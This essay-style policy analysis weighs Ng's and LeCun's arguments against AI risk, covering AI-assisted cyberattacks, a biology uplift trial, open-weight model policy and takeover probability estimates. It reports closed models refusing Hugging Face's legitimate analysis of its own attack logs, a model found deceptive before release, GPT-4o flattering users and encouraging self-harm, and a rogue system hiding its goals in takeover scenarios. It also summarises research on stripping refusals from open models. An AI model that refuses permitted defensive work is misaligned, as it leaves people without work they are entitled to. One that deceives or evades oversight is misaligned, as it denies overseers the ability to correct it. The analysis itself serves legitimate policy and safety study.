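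Japan has published the most striking numbers. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of personal data breaches that companies reported after someone gained unauthorized access to their systems:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
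| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of breaches in October was about five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports 2,094 since April, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, and suggests that AI tools helped with many of the breaches.

However, the Commission's counts don't show which breaches involved AI. They are also preliminary, and a single attack on a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. A company and the contractor holding its data may also both report the same breach. October's jump therefore probably overstates the rise in separate attacks, though the steady climb from June to September is harder to explain this way.

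The American warnings include no figures. On December 5 the FBI said that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The bureau did not name the victims or the culprits (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American government networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

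### Who has the advantage?

Ng was right that AI would help defenders find flaws, but the software maker still has to write a patch, and then thousands of organizations have to install it. In the meantime, an attacker can use AI to look for organizations that haven't installed it.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gave a deeper reason in September for thinking that attackers have the advantage for now. He argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated tool the clear signal it needs to improve, but a defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked. A failed attack also does the attacker very little harm, whereas a bad patch can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive step.

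Ng treated the regional bank as an exception, but it now looks more like the normal case. Most organizations resemble that bank more than the developers of Linux, and hostile states are no longer the only threat to them, because criminals can afford the same tools.

The autumn's events still give skeptics a good argument against catastrophe. The NCSC says that the attackers are using no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attackers' agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. LeCun could fairly say that these are familiar crimes committed faster. However, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss reports of agents doing most of the work in a break-in, as he did in November 2025.

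The NCSC's reassurance also has limits. Many organizations still don't follow security practices that have been known for decades. The agency's November assessment covered the tools that attackers were already using, and the best models are more capable than those. A week later, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organizations to install urgent patches within hours. The skeptics are right that AI has not yet caused a cyber catastrophe, but a year of rapid change gives little reason to expect that to last.

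### Biological weapons

Ng told the Senate he thought bioweapons would remain very difficult to make even with instructions from ChatGPT, because someone would still have to do the laboratory work. Anyone can ask ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, he said, and it will sensibly suggest finding a good coach and training hard, but winning one is still very difficult. He said most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree with him about bioweapons.

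He also wanted researchers to list the steps leading to a catastrophe, estimate the odds of each and multiply them. He did this for extinction and arrived at one in 10 million, but he did not do it for bioweapons.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Ng's analogy. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

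The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The researchers mainly measured how many people in each group completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
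| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The LLM group did no better on the main question. It did somewhat better at growing cells, though chance could explain that difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, as one would expect if the hard part is learning manual skills.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks, and estimated that an LLM makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs make success less likely, to 2.62. The LLM group also got further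 through the procedures, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial supports Ng and LeCun on novices using mid-2025 models. It provides much less evidence about trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and advised on parts of the design but did not control it.

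The trial is also a useful check on the companies' own warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 behind stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 in August. The LLM group could use Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Few of the students learned to do a virologist's work with either model.

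Developers say their newer models are more capable. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two biology thresholds, which concerns help with weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. These are a company's judgments of its own products, and the Boston trial is a reason for caution, because the models of 2025 had also looked better on written tests than they proved in the laboratory. But the trial ended more than a year before these models came out, so it can't show that Anthropic is wrong about them.

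Ng suggested that new cures would give an early warning of bioterrorism. He expected drug companies to be quickly producing many cheap cures before a terrorist with far less money could make a dangerous organism. The warning might well come too late, because cures and weapons aren't equally hard to make. A drug company has to spend years on trials to prove that a treatment is safe and effective, and a terrorist doesn't. Someone could also copy a known virus without inventing anything.

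### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Ng told the Senate that talk of extinction was harmful. He said it put students off a career in AI and might distract Congress and the White House, which have "limited bandwidth", from AI products that were actually risky. Whittaker and other critics of the industry say much the same, although they want far more regulation than he does.

This argument requires several things to be true at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a version in which warnings of extinction create hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success brought in the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

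Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

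The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, as intended, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase may be due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

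One result did give Ng some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, they asked more participants the same question and found no such drop. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever headlines they had read.

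Advocates who want the public to act have reached a similar view of what motivates people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public action.

Ng's argument, though, was about politicians. A survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a Senate committee has limited time, and a morning spent on extinction leaves less of it for medical software. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding or regulators'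 attention.

Congress's record offers some evidence, though no one can know what it would have done without the warnings. Ng made his complaint at the eighth of nine Senate forums on AI, which was about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It has still not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. In California, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he announced his veto of SB 1047, many of them about present harms such as deepfakes.

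The best example for Ng's side is the British summit of November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability or loss of control. The fourth covered bias, elections and all other risks. The British government replied that other bodies were already handling those problems.

Legislators might have done even more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and these examples can't rule that out. But even if the trade-off were proven, how Congress should divide its time would still depend on how likely extinction is. Time spent on extinction is wasted if Ng's figure of one in 10 million is right, but Congress has spent far too little on it if the real figure is anywhere near 1 percent.

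## Are open weights a remedy or a further risk?

LeCun and Ng both favor open weights as a remedy for monopoly. On October 31, 2023, the day before the British AI summit, they signed a letter making that case from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The signatories admitted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

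Open weights were a low-risk remedy in 2023 because open models were weak. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares models on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period. Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model that year, scored 40, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, scored 76. By the summer of 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, and the White House was discussing whether to restrict them.

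### The July letter

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model that rivaled the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. On July 20 Axios reported, according to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, and the White House had considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared for innovation had blocked every such plan, but some of them had since left, and Kimi's success strengthened supporters of restrictions.

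One anonymous source said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. If true, this supports LeCun's accusation better than anything the companies have said in public, but it is one person's account, and it doesn't identify the labs.

On July 24 Huang used his first post on X to share Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Twenty-five companies and organizations signed at first, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google were not among them but added their names over the weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. Masnick (2026) says in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that they signed only after their absence had become the story.

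The open letter had 77 signatories by July 28. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2. By the next day there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

Signatories gave up very little, because the letter doesn't commit them to releasing any weights. OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after it signed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Forlini argues that everyone who spoke up had a business reason to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells more chips when more models are available. Replit, which builds its products on other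 companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may simply not want officials deciding which models a company can offer. The long list therefore shows that a ban had little industry support, but it doesn't show that open weights are safe.

By September Washington had debated a ban and declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's answer on July 27. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

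His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. Open weights hardly matter here, since the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in this case, because developers can't easily add guardrails to them, monitor their use, or withdraw them after release. But he thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would achieve nothing, because terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

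Amodei proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from another developer's model. And all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The testing would only work if it were global, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from a pandemic as anyone.

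He agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He worried that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

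The reply rebuts the claim that Amodei wants a formal ban, but not the concern that he has a conflict of interest. His first two measures would weaken the Chinese companies that make the best open models and charge less than Anthropic. He may favor these measures for the reasons he gives, but they would also help Anthropic's business.

### Competition, control and independence

The letter runs several arguments together, and some are much better than others.

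Open weights lower prices. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* But customers who need the newest abilities still have to buy them from a closed developer. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes open developers as perpetually catching up, because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. On September 1, closed models held the top four places in the ranking that Mozilla uses, and open models held the next four. So competition from open weights mostly limits what companies can charge for abilities that are a few months old. That is enough for many of the startups Ng has in mind, but closed firms still dominate the frontier.

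The argument that open weights give customers control is better. Nobody else can change or retire a model that a customer has downloaded, and private data never has to leave the customer's machines. A downloaded model would have kept working in June, when Fable 5 stopped running.

Few customers can run the largest open models themselves, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a customer needs 35 of them just to load the model. Most customers will rent the chips from a cloud company, though they can at least switch to another if it raises its prices.

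A country gains the most independence from open models when it trains its own. Mozilla's example is a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data. But most countries that adopt open weights will adapt a foreign model, and the best open models come from China. The American leadership promised in the letter's title is also not what a government in Nairobi or Jakarta wants from open models.

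A country that builds on a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi gains independence from Washington but becomes somewhat dependent on Beijing. The supplier can't take back weights it has released, but it can stop publishing new ones. In July Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and, in his next point, for security and controllability. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

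*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy in December, argues that open-weight models also help activists fight authoritarian governments. The retraining of DeepSeek's R1 model supports this argument. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained it to discuss them and published the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this to ChatGPT, whose weights are closed. LeCun wants a variety of models, and open weights allow it because people can change a model whose bias they dislike. Open weights also let people remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

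### Scrutiny, research and defense

Like Ng and the 2023 signatories, the July signatories argue from the success of open-source software. But weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that nobody can read, so outsiders learn what a model does mainly by testing it. Knowing what the model was trained on would help, but Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

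A flawed model is harder to fix once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outsiders found that an update had made the closed model GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and even encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not recall its open model, gpt-oss, in the same way, because people download their own copies, more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI released a corrected version, careful users would install it, but criminals who found the flaw useful would keep the old one.

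Safety research provides a much stronger case for open weights. Scientists often need to look at a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at an answer or whether it is hiding something. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the frontier, and AISI also uses open weights in some of its work. This research bears directly on takeover, because someone has to learn how to detect misaligned goals. Closed developers could give selected scientists the same access, but they would then be choosing who examines their models. The argument supports publishing good models, but it doesn't require publishing the very best one.

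The remaining argument for open weights, made by Nvidia and the other signatories, is that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability. In July, for example, Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyze the logs of an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. The models refused for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own machines, Axios reports.

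This is good evidence that defenders need access, but not that everybody does. Anthropic already gives its least restricted model to vetted partners. But a small hospital won't be on the list, and a company under attack can't wait a week for approval. The signatories therefore have a reasonable case in cybersecurity, though attackers seem to have the advantage for now. Their case is poor in biology, for the reason Amodei gives.

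### What does an open model add?

An instruction that a criminal could find with a search engine is no reason to withhold a model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm from deliberate misuse that they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop, lists in order. Here they are for one threat, a criminal gang that uses AI to break into company networks:

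| Step | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A gang with modest skills wants to break into many companies | The same |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Gangs already use scanning tools and stolen passwords | They can also trick closed models or buy illegally resold access |
| 3. Assess existing defenses | Patches, backups, network monitoring | The same, plus AI that finds flaws, and closed developers who ban abusers |
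| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Little, since open models can't carry out an attack alone | Considerable, since British officials see attackers using cheap open models |
| 5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Defenders can use the same tools | Harder, because AI finds flaws faster than organizations install patches |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainty | How soon models will improve | How many of these attacks would have happened anyway |

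In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies had mostly failed to assess the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. They judged this risk to be low for AI that searches software for flaws, but they expected such assessments to change as models changed. Their method can therefore support releasing one model and withholding its successor.

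An open model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose it is as capable as a closed model. If criminals can easily trick the closed model, the open one adds little risk. If the closed model's developer then improves the safeguards, the open model's marginal risk rises even though the open model hasn't changed.

Comparing each open model with the previous one can also miss a large rise in total risk, because a series of releases can each add only a little without any developer appearing reckless. If every release raised the number of successful attacks by 5 percent, ten releases would raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

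*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison on the day of release is inconclusive because people keep modifying the model afterward. It recommends the strictest testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones. That makes sense when examiners are scarce, but a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. If the best closed models can help make a biological weapon, an open model six months behind them may soon be able to as well, without their safeguards.

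### Do safeguards survive?

The filters and monitoring that a closed developer uses don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model. The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model itself, above all its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can remove them.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with real expertise and a budget of a million dollars or more. They trained away nearly all of the model's refusals without making it less capable, then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, the modified model still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high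 risk. In outside tests on biology, it did about as well as o3. It was at best slightly ahead of other open models, but the researchers had not modified those models in the same way, so their scores probably understated what they could do. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release gpt-oss.

The company was judging its own product, but it was right to test what someone determined to abuse the model could do with it. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open model whose developer reported such a test before release.

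They also review attempts to make safeguards harder to remove. Even the best of these methods fail within several hundred steps of retraining when outside testers attack them, which is a small amount of work. Some newer methods withstand thousands of steps, but running that many may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars.

The most durable protection so far comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in some cases a second program checked the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others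 on unrelated subjects. They resisted learning the dangerous material through 10,000 steps of retraining on it, over ten times as long as models protected by other methods.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's. O'Brien and colleagues also found a major weakness in the defense. A model can still use a dangerous fact it never learned if someone supplies the text, for example through a web search. None of the defenses they tried withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied documents.

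OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. It had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as one would expect without those cuts. The remaining data may have been enough to learn the subject from. Filtering is also more practical for some dangers than others. A model can do most jobs without advanced virology, but much of the knowledge it needs to secure a network is also useful for breaking into one.

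Some leading open developers seem to make little effort to prevent misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in hacking and in biology with possible military uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so an attacker would not have had to remove any safeguards to get help with these tasks.

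### A few months' warning

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies a similar comparison to hacking:

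| Who measured it | What | Lag | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 93 days | December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 177 days | December 2026 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 |

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, and by 8 to 10 months on tests that developers can't see in advance. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The best open model therefore probably trails the best model in existence by more than 93 days.

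The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 and has the same general score as Claude Fable 5, the model that Washington closed to foreigners in June. Anyone in the world can now download Ergo. The matching score doesn't mean that Ergo hacks as well as Fable did, and the table suggests it may not. Still, the order looks rather futile if its aim was to keep such ability from foreigners for long.

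AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to a closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals get an equivalent without safeguards. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including Britain and the United States, and argues that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be confined to well-meaning users. "Moot" goes too far, because a lag of half a year gives a software company a long time to fix known flaws, although it helps organizations that install patches late much less.

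Even organizations that act promptly have less time than the lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, an open model, used a browser maker's published fixes to work out how to attack users who had not yet received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Amodei says he opposes a ban and wants tests. Whether these differ depends on how the examiner treats safeguards that users can remove.

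A closed model and an open model might contain the same knowledge about dangerous viruses. If an examiner tests them as shipped, both may refuse every dangerous question and pass. But someone will soon publish a copy of the open model that refuses nothing, so a sensible examiner would first try to strip the safeguards, as OpenAI did. The open model would then fail, while the closed one would pass because its filters and monitoring stay in place. The same rule applies to both, but above a certain level of dangerous knowledge, no open model could pass it with today's safeguards.

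Mandatory testing would thus ban open weights above that level and delay their release below it. Amodei wants the tests, rather than a decision made in advance, to determine whether open models are riskier. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training open models more safely. If such methods work, more open models could pass. For now, a developer's best chance of passing is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

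Masnick's complaint that Anthropic accepts open weights while wanting to ban everything that makes them good is unfair if the test is narrow and covers only help with building weapons. Few people choose an open model for its knowledge of virology, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after worst-case testing. The complaint would be fair if a law measured danger by general ability or computing power, because the law would then cover good models whether or not they could help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic's own October draft sets a low computing threshold, which is a reason to watch closely how laws measure danger.

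An examiner could also block a release by delaying the decision. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. When officials license speech, American courts usually require clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Those protections would be valuable here whether or not weights are speech.

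Foreign developers are the harder problem. An American law would bind Amazon and Meta but not China's Moonshot, and Americans could still download Moonshot's Kimi models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can help only at certain points in the supply chain. Testing only in the United States might mainly reduce the number of American open models, which would please neither side. Amodei is right that testing has to be global, but he can only hope that China will agree.

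### Positions in between

Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits and the risks of open weights to the same properties. No company can cut off a hospital that runs its own copy of an open model, or a ransomware gang that does the same. Releasing weights to counter monopoly can therefore make misuse worse, and restricting release to prevent misuse leaves more power with the closed firms. Open weights also affect the risk of takeover. If a developer discovers after release that its model has dangerous goals of its own, the developer can switch off a closed model but not the copies of an open one.

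People who accept both concerns have proposed several compromises, including staged release. A developer first gives a model to a small group, watches for unexpected uses, and then widens access until it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this as a way to learn about problems while there is still time to change the plan. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, but the earlier stages can give defenders a head start. For instance, a developer could let hospitals and software makers use a model that is good at hacking for six months before everyone else gets it.

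A developer can also publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so nobody can run the whole model without permission. This makes the model slower and denies customers the independence they wanted, and attackers might still reconstruct the missing part. This approach is better as a temporary stage than as a substitute for open weights.

Kapoor and colleagues note that cloud companies that specialize in hosting models know which ones they are running, so developers could also work with them on some forms of monitoring for abuse. A model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of expensive chips, which many attackers would have to rent. But this protection is temporary, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer catch up with the frontier within about a year.

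Capability thresholds do most to reduce the conflict, provided that they measure specific dangers. Ng's startups and LeCun's national assistants need models that are good at languages, law, accounting and many other things, but hardly any of them need to know how to make a virus more infectious. Biologists who do could use a closed model whose developer checks who they are. Hacking is harder to separate out because engineers who protect servers need much of the same knowledge as criminals who attack them. A developer who publishes a strong programming model will therefore publish some of that knowledge too, and can at most give defenders time to prepare.

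## Do they offer any argument against takeover itself?

They do. Ng and LeCun have each argued directly that AI will not take control, quite apart from what they say about motives, monopoly and misuse. Ng thinks a takeover that kills everyone would require several very unlikely things to happen together. LeCun thinks that machines will have no wish for power and that engineers can keep them safe. Their arguments attack different premises of the takeover argument:

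| Premise | Ng | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build very capable AI | Not for decades | Agrees, but not soon and not with LLMs alone |
| 2. Its goals may differ from what people intended | AI already knows that people want it to do no harm | Engineers can build in objectives and guardrails |
| 3. Such goals give it reason to seek power | No separate argument | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate, and safeguards can outweigh other reasons |
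| 4. People may fail to stop it | Others would notice, and the means of killing everyone are hard to get | Progress is gradual, and machines are open to physical attack |

### Ng's one in 10 million

In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, Ng told the Senate he had spoken with many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still saw no "plausible path" to it. He said most of their arguments boil down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He added that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. He is right that nobody can prove such a negative, but his comparison leaves out that several of the world's richest companies are trying to build very capable AI.

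Ng also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people overestimate the chance of a disaster they can easily picture. This was one of his reasons for estimating catastrophes step by step. His example covers the next 100 years:

| Step | Ng's reason for doubting it | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law | Under 0.1% |
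| Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it | Companies and universities are getting better at spotting AI risks | Under 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | It would probably have to make Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards protect tools such as nuclear weapons | Under 1% |

The product is one in 10 million (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01). Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said he meant it to illustrate a method, not to give a definitive answer. He admitted some of his assumptions were debatable but still believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

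The method is useful because it makes people say which step they doubt. But the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who put the three steps at 5, 30 and 30 percent would get 0.45 percent, which is 45,000 times Ng's estimate. Ng supports each of his numbers with only a sentence or two, which is too little to rule out the higher ones.

Ng's first number is the hardest to defend. If three companies each train one leading system a year, they will train 300 in a century. For the total risk to stay at 0.1 percent, each system could have only about a 1 in 300,000 chance of adopting such a goal, and developers have no test that could confirm a chance that low. Ng's reason for the number, that AI already knows what people want, is also weak because a system could know this and still act against it, just as most embezzlers know that embezzlement is illegal.

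At least one leading system has since turned out badly misaligned. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. That does not mean the model wanted to wipe out humanity, and OpenAI caught the problem before release, which is encouraging for Ng's second step. But Ng's 0.1 percent now has to rest on misaligned systems almost never having goals that dangerous, rather than on misalignment being rare.

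The steps also depend on one another. A system with a dangerous goal has reason to hide it, and the skill that lets it fool its developers would help it obtain money or weapons. Suppose nine in ten rogue systems are too weak to escape notice or to gain the means to take over, and the tenth has a 10 percent chance of each. The average chance of each is then 1 percent, as Ng estimated. But the chance that a rogue system manages both is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), ten times what Ng gets by multiplying the two averages. That raises his total to one in a million.

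Dependence between the steps can't raise the total much further. Even if the 1 percent of rogue systems that escape notice always gained the means as well, the total would be only one in 100,000. Ng may also have made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. In that case he made no mathematical mistake, but he was very confident that people or other AI systems would catch a machine clever enough to deceive its makers.

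A bigger problem is that Ng estimated the chance of extinction, and takeover is a broader outcome. His rogue system must have a goal that involves everyone's death and be able to achieve it. A system that aimed only to keep running and gather resources would need neither. It might keep people alive for years to maintain the power stations. His estimate is therefore weak evidence of how likely AI is to take lasting control.

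Ng also considered only one path to takeover. Bengio describes others, including the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Ten paths as unlikely as Ng's would still have a combined probability of only about one in a million. But the gradual handover may be far more likely than Ng's path, because it requires no secret plan or nuclear weapons, and each step might save somebody money.

Ng also says that anyone counting the risks of AI should count the risks it reduces, such as pandemics and climate change. That is a good reason not to give up AI lightly, but it has no bearing on whether AI would stay under control.

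### Carlsmith's rival estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same method to the same worry in a 2021 report and got a very different number. He asked how likely AI is to take power from humanity for good by 2070. Each of his estimates assumes that the steps before it have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
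| They have good reason to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look useful | 40% |
| Some systems in use grab power and do enormous damage | 65% |
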